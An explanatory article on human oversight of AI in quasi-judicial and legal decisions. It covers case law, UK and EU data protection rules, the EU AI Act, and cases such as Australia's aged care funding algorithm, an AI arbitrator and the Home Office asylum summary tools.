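# Human oversight of AI in quasi-judicial and legal decisions, and how regulators can check that it is real

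## What quasi-judicial decisions are and what human oversight of them means

A quasi-judicial decision is one in which a body or firm, not necessarily a court, finds facts about a person's case, applies rules to them and settles a right, duty or penalty. Asylum offices, benefit agencies, arbitrators and licensing boards make such decisions, and so does a delivery platform that suspends a courier's account for alleged fraud. Human oversight of AI in these decisions means that a person checks, approves or can stop what the AI system does.

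Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. The Iowa Supreme Court held in *Buechele v. Ray* (1974) that a body other than a court exercises a judicial function when it must give notice and a chance to be heard, or when it determines people's rights by using discretion to find facts and apply the law to them. Hawaii's *§91-1 Definitions* limits the related term "contested case" to proceedings in which the law requires an opportunity for an agency hearing. The courier's suspension would fall outside that definition, although it takes away income much as losing a licence does. General rule-making falls outside even the wider sense of the term. The law school Mitchell Hamline explains that a contested case settles the rights of specific persons, while rule-making sets standards for society at large.

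### The steps of a decision

Suppose a claimant, Irene Castell, receives a care allowance. The allowance is for anyone who needs another person's help to wash or dress on at least four days a week. At her yearly interview, she says she has about two good days a week, when she manages alone. The benefits office is considering stopping her allowance.

- **Notice.** The office writes to her before it acts. The letter gives the reason (the office believes that she can wash and dress alone) and a date by which she can answer.
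- **Evidence.** The office has the interview transcript and a doctor's note. Castell sees what the office relies on, disputes it, and adds a statement from the sister who helps her.
- **Findings of fact.** An official decides what is true: she needs help on five days a week.
- **Application of the rule.** Five days is more than the four that the rule requires, so the allowance continues. Often this step is harder. If the sister only stands by in case of a fall, someone has to judge whether that is "help".
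- **Reasons.** The decision letter states the facts found, the evidence for them and the rule.
- **Appeal.** If the office decides against her, an independent body can look at the case again, and a court may review that body's decision.

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court judgment about welfare payments in New York City, includes most of this list. The Court held that the city could not stop a person's aid without first giving notice with reasons and a chance to present evidence orally and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official had to base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for it. The Court added that this first hearing did not have to be a full "quasi-judicial trial", because a fuller hearing was available later.

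New York already had extensive human review of decisions to stop aid. A caseworker recommended stopping it, a supervisor had to agree, and a more senior official then reviewed the file if the recipient asked. The U.S. Supreme Court still found the procedure inadequate, because the recipient could not appear before the official who made the final decision. The Court reasoned in part that the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient, and so could not safely be left to present the recipient's side. The same concern arises when an official reads a version of the facts that software has prepared.

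### Where an AI system enters

An AI system can take over any of several tasks in Castell's case, and an error reaches her differently from each.

| Task | What the system does | How an error reaches Castell |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Picks her file for reassessment because her record resembles those of people who recovered | She faces a review that a neighbour with the same condition does not |
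| Summarising | Reduces the interview to six lines, including "manages alone on good days" | The sentence is true, but the number of good days has gone |
| Scoring | Rates her need for care at 3 out of 10 | The number gives no sign of which facts produced it |
| Recommending | Proposes that the office stop the allowance | The official looks for a reason to disagree instead of starting from the file |
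| Drafting | Writes the decision letter | Fluent reasons appear whether or not any official held them |
| Deciding | Stops the payment | Nobody looks at the case before the money stops |

Only the last row is a solely automated decision, meaning one taken with no meaningful human involvement, but the earlier rows can come close to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that a recommendation results from a chain of choices about which data matter and what to infer from them. If a person accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs the decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls this "quasi-automation" and gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending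 as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating. High agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, because officers would also follow a tool that was usually right, and the EDPS doesn't report how often this one was.

An AI agent carries out several of these tasks in sequence without a person between them. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a report on how UK regulators view the technology, describes an agent as a system that plans and acts in a loop to complete multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention at each step. A system that only retrieves information does not qualify. In Castell's case an agent might open the file, summarise the interview, score her need, draft the letter and schedule the end of the payment. The omission of "two good days" from the summary would then affect the score and, through it, the letter.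 An official who compared the three would find that they agreed, and would have to go back to the transcript to find the error.

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects AI agents to increase automated decision-making, but its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI also describes many uses as unproven or still in development. The organisations that develop or deploy an agent remain responsible for its compliance with data protection law.

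### Three places for the human

The reviewer is the person who checks, approves or signs what the system produces. The reviewer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its decisions. The provider is whoever built the system. A reviewer can act before a decision takes effect, while the system is making decisions, or after the affected person complains.

People often use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A human in the loop reviews a decision before it takes effect, and nothing can happen without her, so she is part of the decision process. The paper compares her to a gate. An official has this role if Castell's letter leaves the office only with the official's approval. A human on the loop watches a system that runs by default, and her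 role is to correct it. The paper compares her to a switch. An official has this role if the letters go out at six o'clock unless someone stops them.

Watching can happen at different times. An official may monitor decisions live, inspect last week's decisions, or set limits in advance, such as a rule that the system may never stop an allowance without a recent medical report. A weekly inspection can improve next month's decisions but comes too late for Castell's payment. Baum and Laux count a check of a whole batch as live if it happens before the letters go out, even if the letters have waited for days.

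The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft guidance on automated decision-making, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. *Human involvement* is people's part in making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated. *Human intervention* is a review that the affected person can demand after a solely automated decision. The ICO does not accept spot checks as intervention, because the organisation starts them, not the affected person. It also wants the reviewer to consider any new evidence the person supplies, along with the data the system used.

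Review after the fact can come too late when a decision takes away somebody's income. The ICO gives organisations a month to act on a request, with up to two further months for complex cases. New York also offered a later hearing, with repayment of anything wrongly withheld, but the U.S. Supreme Court found this insufficient because an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The state had set time limits, but counsel conceded at the hearing that officials did not keep to them. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to go on paying people to whom it owed nothing, often with no hope of recovering the money. The majority accepted that cost. The New York officials argued that hearings after termination saved money because most people accepted the termination without challenge. For the same reason, a safeguard that depends on complaints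 leaves most decisions unexamined.

### Why approving everything can mean overseeing little

A person who must approve every case can exercise less oversight than one who only monitors the system. Suppose an official approves 120 files in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. No letter goes out without her approval, but if she approves whatever arrives, she is not overseeing the system, because every claimant would get the same result without her. Suppose a colleague approves no files but oversees the system by checking its results. He notices that the number of stopped allowances has doubled among people interviewed by telephone, reads ten of the transcripts, finds that the summaries leave out how often people need help, and halts the system.

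Baum and Laux argue for this conclusion but do not test it by measuring the two arrangements against each other. They add that an official whose click keeps the process moving is part of the process she has to judge. They propose either giving someone further from the daily work the job of watching for patterns, or designing the system to make disagreements visible.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users of its own coding agent sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests when a task needs dozens of steps. The company now offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan first and can still interrupt the work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. A programmer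 soon finds out when a program does not run, but a benefits office may never find out that it wrongly refused someone, so its staff have less chance to learn when to intervene.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring, and they think real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting agents. A person who studies totals will also miss the error in Castell's summary if it is a one-off. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight, with one person correcting individual outputs, another looking for faults across many cases, and a third enforcing legal and contractual duties.

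### Nominal and meaningful oversight

Oversight is nominal when the review step exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes. Human involvement is meaningful when someone able and authorised to change the decision considers the case itself, not just the machine's account of it, before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment by independent means. An official could do so after reading Castell's transcript, but not from the six-line summary alone, however conscientious she is.

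Human overseers need authority as much as attention. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and the EDPS cites the episode as an example of symbolic oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control and can turn the overseer into a scapegoat.

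Regulators can judge whether oversight is meaningful by its conditions or by its result. The ICO says the reviewer should have discretion, suitable training and access to the relevant data. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. An inspector can check many of the ICO's conditions from job descriptions, training files and access rights. Improvement is harder to check, because an official who studies a correct recommendation before approving it leaves the same signature as one who never opened the file. The two officials differ in what they would have done if the recommendation had been wrong, which an inspector cannot tell from a single file.

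### What oversight is for

People ask at least four things of a review step. The first is accuracy, meaning fewer wrong decisions. The second is fairness to the individual, who should be able to answer the case against her and have someone consider her circumstances. The third is accountability, which requires an identifiable person or organisation to explain the decision and answer for it. The fourth is legitimacy, which depends on how the people subject to the decision, including those who lose, regard it.

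The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning gives some support to all four. The Court called for a hearing because the risk of "honest error or irritable misjudgment" was too great and because the recipient needed a chance to contest the facts. It required stated reasons so that officials could show that they had followed the rules and the evidence. It also linked the secure provision of welfare to people's dignity and to avoiding a widespread sense of unjustified frustration.

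A single review step can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An official who corrects errors in the summaries makes the decisions more accurate, but if she records no reasons, nobody can hold her or the office to account. If an official listens patiently to Castell and then signs the letter the system had already drafted, Castell may feel fairly treated and still lose an allowance she is entitled to. If reviewers use their discretion mostly to make exceptions for claimants who argue well, they correct some errors but give equally deserving people different results. Anyone who wants to know whether oversight works first has to say which of these purposes it is meant to serve.

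### The bodies that can check

The word "regulator" in this field covers several kinds of body with different interests. Data protection authorities, such as the ICO, enforce the rules on how organisations use personal data, including in automated decisions. AI market surveillance authorities check whether AI systems on the market meet legal requirements. Ombudsmen investigate complaints about how public bodies or firms have treated people, while inspectorates examine services whether or not anyone has complained. Court administrations manage the courts' staff and computer systems, and often decide which software judges can use. Legal profession regulators license and discipline lawyers, and can hold them responsible for work that an AI system drafted.

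## Where AI already makes or shapes these decisions

In Australian aged care, an algorithm sets a person's level of funding, and the assessor who interviewed her cannot change it. A British asylum caseworker who receives a machine-written summary of an interview is free to ignore it. The main cases, starting with those that leave staff the least room, are these:

| System | What it produces | What a person can change | Status in late 2026 |
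|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australian aged care | A funding level | The answers that go in, but not the level that comes out | In use since November 2025 |
| Automated determinations, Australian disability insurance | A judgement that would otherwise fall to an official | Disputed | Parliament has passed new laws for the scheme |
| AI arbitrator, United States | A draft award | The whole draft | On offer for some construction disputes |
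| Asylum tools, UK Home Office | Summaries of interviews and of country policy | The decision, which the caseworker still makes | In use by all asylum caseworkers |
| Benefit risk model, UK welfare department | A selection of claims to examine | The outcome of the selected claims | Trials and some live use |
| Judges' own tools | Summaries and draft text | Everything | In use in some courts |

### Aged care in Australia

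The Australian government's Support at Home programme pays for care that helps older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and how urgent they are. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, worth 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. According to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* in the Hindustan Times, an error of one level changes a person's funding by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

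An assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it. The health department had promised assessors an override in early guidance, as the aged care news site HelloCare (2026) reports, but dropped it. Officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form before launch.

The case for a binding result is consistency. Two assessors can rate the same person differently, whereas an algorithm gives everyone with the same answers the same level. But it also repeats any scoring mistake. If it gives too little weight to dementia, every applicant with dementia gets too little support, and no assessor can correct it. The Hindustan Times article raises this possibility for people with cognitive, safety or complex care needs. The designers relied on experts' estimates of the support a given set of answers called for. No public study has compared the levels with the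 care people turned out to need, so nobody outside the department can tell how often the algorithm is right.

A trained assessor gathers all the evidence, but this arrangement lacks meaningful human involvement in the sense used here. She considers the case but controls only the answers entered into the algorithm, and has no authority to change the result. If she ticked the wrong box, correcting the answer may produce the right level, and Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that assessment errors can now be corrected. If every answer was accurate and the algorithm still produced too low a level, she could raise it only by entering something untrue.

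Applicants can ask the department for an internal review. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 such requests since November, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By mid-June 2026 HelloCare put the number at 989, against 170 in the whole financial year 2024–25 under the previous system, or roughly nine times as many per month. The increase is a sign of trouble, but it is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong, because a new programme with heavy press coverage would attract more requests even if its results were no worse, and some people with too little funding never ask. Applicants also often don't know which answers led to their level, so it is hard for them to say what is wrong with it.

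The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, denies that the tool is AI, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. He may be right if the algorithm is a fixed scoring formula with no part learned from data. The label makes little difference to an applicant, because the assessor cannot override the result either way. It matters more to anyone checking the tool, because a fixed formula is much easier to inspect than a language model. Someone with access to the formula could work out exactly which answers move a person from one level to the next.

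In 2026 the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to restore the override. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underrated a person's needs or priority. On that description, assessors could raise a level but not lower it, so overrides would leave overrated cases uncorrected and could only add to the programme's cost.

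The Senate passed the bill although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported on 2 July that Rae, under pressure, had promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight for contested results. The Coalition replied that only legislation would guarantee human oversight. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, describes a route for escalating disputed cases that still gives assessors no general power to override the tool's results.

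The bill does not appear to have become law. iTnews described it as still waiting for the lower house, and a Senate committee later called again for a change in the law in an interim report, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has made the same recommendation. Ministers have promised an independent review of the assessments for the first half of 2027, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

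### Disability insurance and the automation of judgement

The aged care tool applies a scoring scheme to answers that a person has supplied. Australia's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities, went further by allowing computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as cases in which someone exercises discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms a state of mind.

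One such question is whether Irene Castell's sister gives "help" by standing by, and reasonable officials could disagree about it. A computer can also answer it, but there may be no correct answer to test the result against. Ed Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would allow automation where the law ordinarily relies on human judgement, and that people would find it harder to get an automated decision reviewed.

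Parliament has since passed new laws for the scheme (NDIS, 2026). The iTnews account describes the bill before it passed, so the final text may differ. Even if the law allows the agency running the scheme to automate determinations, the agency may not have begun to do so.

The agency's plans were in dispute even before the bill. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate people's support plans and that staff would be unable to amend them. Later that month the agency said that trained staff would always approve plans. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* sets out both accounts. The two are compatible, because staff could approve every plan without being able to change any of them. In that case, their approval would protect participants only if they could also reject a plan.

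By contrast, a private member's bill introduced by the independent MP Kate Chaney on 7 September 2026 would generally prevent federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would also have to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. This account comes from a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which lists the bill as still before Parliament. The government has separately asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions.

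### An arbitrator that writes the first draft

In arbitration, parties resolve a dispute privately by agreeing to accept the decision, called an award, of someone they choose or an institution appoints. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, without a hearing. Both sides must opt in. AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

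The parties submit their claims and documents, and the system summarises them. Each party checks whether the summary of its case is correct. The system then analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where she disagrees and issues the award in her own name.

The parties check the summary early enough for their corrections to affect the decision. Suppose a builder claims for 40 days of delay and the summary mentions only the 25 days caused by late drawings. The builder knows her own case and has money at stake, so she is likely to notice the omission, which an arbitrator with only the summary and the draft would miss. The check is less useful for the next stage, because an accurate summary does not show that the system weighed the evidence properly or read the contract correctly. The arbitrator has to check those steps, starting from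 a finished text that already proposes a winner.

A system trained on past arbitration awards can learn arbitrators' common mistakes along with their sound practice, and an arbitrator with the same professional habits may not notice those mistakes.

AAA-ICDR, which has a commercial interest in the service, claims it is faster and cheaper than ordinary arbitration. Some of the saving would come from routine tasks, such as sorting documents and typing up the history of the dispute. Some could come from the arbitrator spending less time on the evidence, and a total for hours saved would not show how much came from each. The risk is smaller here than in welfare or asylum cases, since both parties chose the procedure and can afford to dispute a construction contract.

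### The Home Office's asylum tools

An asylum caseworker at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, has to read an interview transcript that can run to 50 pages or more and compare the claimant's account with official information about her country. The department has a tool for each task. Asylum Case Summarisation produces a short summary of the transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions by finding and summarising the department's country policy notes. The caseworker then makes the decision. The Home Office describes the technology only as a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

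Neither tool recommends an outcome, but both affect what the caseworker knows when deciding. For example, a claimant might tell the interviewer that police detained her twice, first for protesting and then for sheltering her wanted brother. If the summary mentions only the first arrest, the caseworker may search the policy notes for the treatment of protesters and never look up the treatment of wanted men's relatives. The second arrest would still be in the transcript, but the summary would give the caseworker no reason to look for it.

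The Home Office piloted the tools between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the summary tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group without it logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent. In a separate trial, the policy search saved 37 minutes per case. All the times were self-reported.

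Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without the tool, and the Home Office inferred that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. Because the known faulty summaries had already been removed, the checks provide little evidence of what happens when a caseworker receives one.

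The caseworkers had mixed views. Of the 26 who answered the first survey, 77 per cent thought the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. Nearly a quarter were not fully confident in it. The summaries had no page references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted something in a summary therefore had to search the whole transcript, and some interviewees said they saved little time as a result.

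All caseworkers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. The specialists no longer read every summary, and between April and July 2026 they checked 203. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, but gives no result for the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

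These counts give two failure rates, 22 per cent (45 of 203) and 15 per cent (30 of 203). Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both are significantly higher than the 9 per cent in the pilot. The lower rate is safer to use because it counts only summaries that failed on a second look. The comparison with the pilot is still shaky, because the campaigners found it unclear how the specialists test for a failure, and the pilot's reviewers may have used another standard. If the 203 were a random sample, sampling error alone would put the true rate behind the 15 per cent between about 10 and 20 per cent.

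The marking scheme may also miss the most dangerous errors. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's rule that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score alone does not fail a summary. The summary of Castell's interview that left out her number of good days could pass, since every sentence in it was true.

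Open Rights Group says the specialists checked just 0.3 per cent of summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and if there were fewer, the share checked was higher. A random sample of 203 gives a usable estimate of the failure rate whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000, but the low share means that almost every faulty summary reached a caseworker without anyone having caught it first. At a failure rate of 15 per cent, 70,000 summaries would include about 10,000 faulty ones. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months.

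Alex Norris, then the responsible Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding one (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). He added that the department's regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. If caseworkers do read everything, a faulty summary should do limited harm, because reading the transcript will correct its errors.

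Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This objection is good but not conclusive. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summary reminded them what a claim was about, and someone who knows the outline of a long document can read it faster without skipping any of it. Total reading times fit both explanations. The Home Office could find out more by logging which pages caseworkers open and for how long, or by checking whether they notice a fact that the summary left out.

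The claimant is best placed to notice an omission, but she can only correct the record of her interview and never sees the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that the department does not specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. The builder in the arbitration can check the AI's version of her case, though she has far less to lose than an asylum seeker.

The policy search has had even less checking since its launch. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it. By August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped. In the pilot, users found the search's answers and references sufficient for 82 per cent of their queries. By design, they must open the full policy note before relying on the search.

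It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. The figures show that minutes saved in a pilot need not lead to more decisions, but they don't show that the tools slowed the system, because staffing, the mix of claims or policy changes could account for both changes.

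Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, which may affect the facts it selects, but much of its evidence comes from ministers' letters and the Home Office's replies to information requests. No independent body has yet audited the tools, though the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may do so. The inspectorate has asked the group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), but would not confirm that it was considering an inspection. The Home Office replied that it monitors the tools regularly and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

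### Choosing whose claim to examine

An AI system can affect a decision before anyone looks at the case. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has trialled machine learning to select benefit claims for review. One of its models scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for fraud risk. A caseworker examines the high-scoring requests and decides whether to pay.

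The caseworker has full authority over each claim that reaches her, but she has no control over which claims the model selects and never sees the ones it passes over. If Castell's file came to her with a high score, she could clear it after an hour's work, but Castell would still have waited for her money while her neighbour got his at once. Even a careful caseworker cannot tell from her own files whether the model disproportionately selects people from particular groups, because she would need to compare those files with claims that the model did not select. A fairness assessment released in 2024 showed that the department's own analysts had made such comparisons and found statistically significant disparities between groups.

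### Judges who use the tools themselves

A judge who asks an AI tool to summarise a bundle of documents has more control than any of the officials above. She chooses when to use the tool, has the documents in front of her and writes the decision. In its guidance, the judiciary of England and Wales permits judges to use AI this way and holds each judge personally responsible for whatever appears in her name. In a 2025 decision, a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used a Microsoft tool to summarise the papers and had checked the summaries for accuracy.

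Because he disclosed this, the parties knew where to look if they thought he had missed something. Otherwise, they would have had no reason to suspect that he had used a summary of their evidence. A judge has no supervisor who samples her files, so an appeal is usually the only outside check on how she used the tool.

Chinese courts have gone further in using AI to help write judgments. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system based on a large language model that assists judges at many stages, from filing to the draft judgment. China's Supreme People's Court had barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges in 2022 and left responsibility with the judge. A Shenzhen judge who starts from a machine's draft is in much the same position as the arbitrator in a construction dispute. She can rewrite the draft, but nobody can tell from the formal rule how often she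 does.

### How far agents have come

None of the systems in use here is an agent that takes a case from opening the file to final decision by itself. The Home Office's two tools do separate jobs, and the caseworker moves between them, deciding what to ask the policy search after reading about the claim. The AI arbitrator comes closest because it summarises, analyses and drafts in sequence, but the parties check its work partway through and a person issues the award.

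An agent that joined such steps together would carry an omission through all of them, as in Castell's case. The caseworker would also no longer need to form her own idea of the claim to search the policy notes, so she would have one less chance to notice what was missing.

The most far-reaching plans concern legal powers more than working systems. The Australian disability bill provided for computers to make evaluative judgements, but that does not mean they routinely do so. The aged care tool, which restricts staff the most, carries out a single step and may be no more than a scoring formula. Assessors had no say because the department removed their power to override the tool, and a far more capable system could leave that power in place.

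## What the law requires of the human who decides

The Australian assessor who fills in a questionnaire but cannot change the funding level would not count as a decision-maker under British data protection law. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision can still be automated if a person only enters the data and the system does the rest. Courts reviewing an official's decision, however, usually presume that whoever signed it also made it, and the person affected has to show otherwise.

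Data protection and AI law regulate how organisations use automated systems, while a separate, older body of law on who may decide protects a party's right to a decision from the person who considered the case. A refusal that an AI system drafted and an official signed can break data protection law even if a claim that the official never really decided it fails.

### When human involvement is only a token

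Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must offer safeguards, including human intervention when the person asks for it.

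Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that puts a person into the process can argue that the rule does not apply to it. In joint guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), Europe's data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

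The EU Court of Justice extended the rule in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general account and said that its customers took the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no effective right to an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

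After *SCHUFA*, an official's signature does not prove that the official made the decision. Suppose a contractor scores Irene Castell's need for care at 3 out of 10, and the benefits office stops almost every allowance with a score below 4. The score may then be the decision, even if an official looks at each file before signing. The office could answer, as the Durham police might have done, that its officials judge each case and usually find the score right, but it would then have to explain what the officials add. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the judgment came after the UK left the EU.

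In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, including some whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed those cases, but the court found the human involvement largely symbolic because Uber had not shown that its staff had contributed much to the outcome. The ruling follows from the GDPR's general principle that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance, so the drivers did not have to prove that nobody had thought about their cases.

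### The British and Dutch tests

The UK has replaced Article 22 with new provisions, starting with Article 22A, which make meaningful human involvement the test. In its draft of 31 March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria for the reviewer, which it does not regard as exhaustive. She should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
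- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before anyone's case arises. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

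An office can meet the first four criteria before any case arrives by arranging the work properly, training its staff and giving them the powers they need. Only the fifth depends on what the reviewer does with a particular file. In the ICO's example, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. The human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

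In a similar example from the Dutch authority, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because she clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that she had a dentist's appointment that day. The clocking-in data were correct, so a reviewer who looked only at them would have confirmed the result. The authority therefore asks whether reviewers can get information that the algorithm lacks, and whether they can correct or disregard the information it used. It warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which facts matter. The wording of the British criterion requires only attention to the data behind the decision, although a reviewer who ignored an obvious excuse could hardly claim to have used her discretion.

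The difference would matter for Castell if her sister's statement never reached the system. An official who checked the summary against the interview would have faithfully considered the system's data but still missed evidence that the allowance should continue.

The Dutch document, a consultation text from March 2025, uses "human intervention" for review before a decision, which the ICO would call "involvement". It groups its advice under people, technology, process and governance, and is explicitly not a checklist. The authority doesn't assume that more human discretion always improves a decision, because reviewers have biases of their own and a request for extra information can itself burden the person concerned. It also warns organisations against perfecting the review of a decision that is unethical in the first place.

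British law is now more permissive than Article 22 in that an organisation may generally take solely automated decisions if it provides the safeguards. But if a decision relies even partly on special category data, which include information about health, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation. Decisions about disability benefits, care and many asylum claims involve such data. In these cases, whether the reviewer's part was meaningful can determine whether the office was allowed to decide in this way.

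A fixed scoring formula for care resembles one of the ICO's examples of automated decisions, a system that evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. A government could still argue that a simple formula falls outside the British rules. The ICO does not count it as a decision by the system when software merely applies a rule that a human has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. But the payment-card rule involves no assessment of a person, so it is much less like a care formula than the benefits example is.

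### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest general duties apply to the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, examining asylum applications, and deciding whether to promote or dismiss workers. Point 8 of the annex covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

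Article 14 requires the provider to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4), the system must enable the reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. Castell's official would need to know, for example, if the summaries tend to leave out how often something happens;
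- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act mentions in particular systems that supply information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly. A score of 3 out of 10 is of little use to an official who doesn't know what the scale measures;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
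- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

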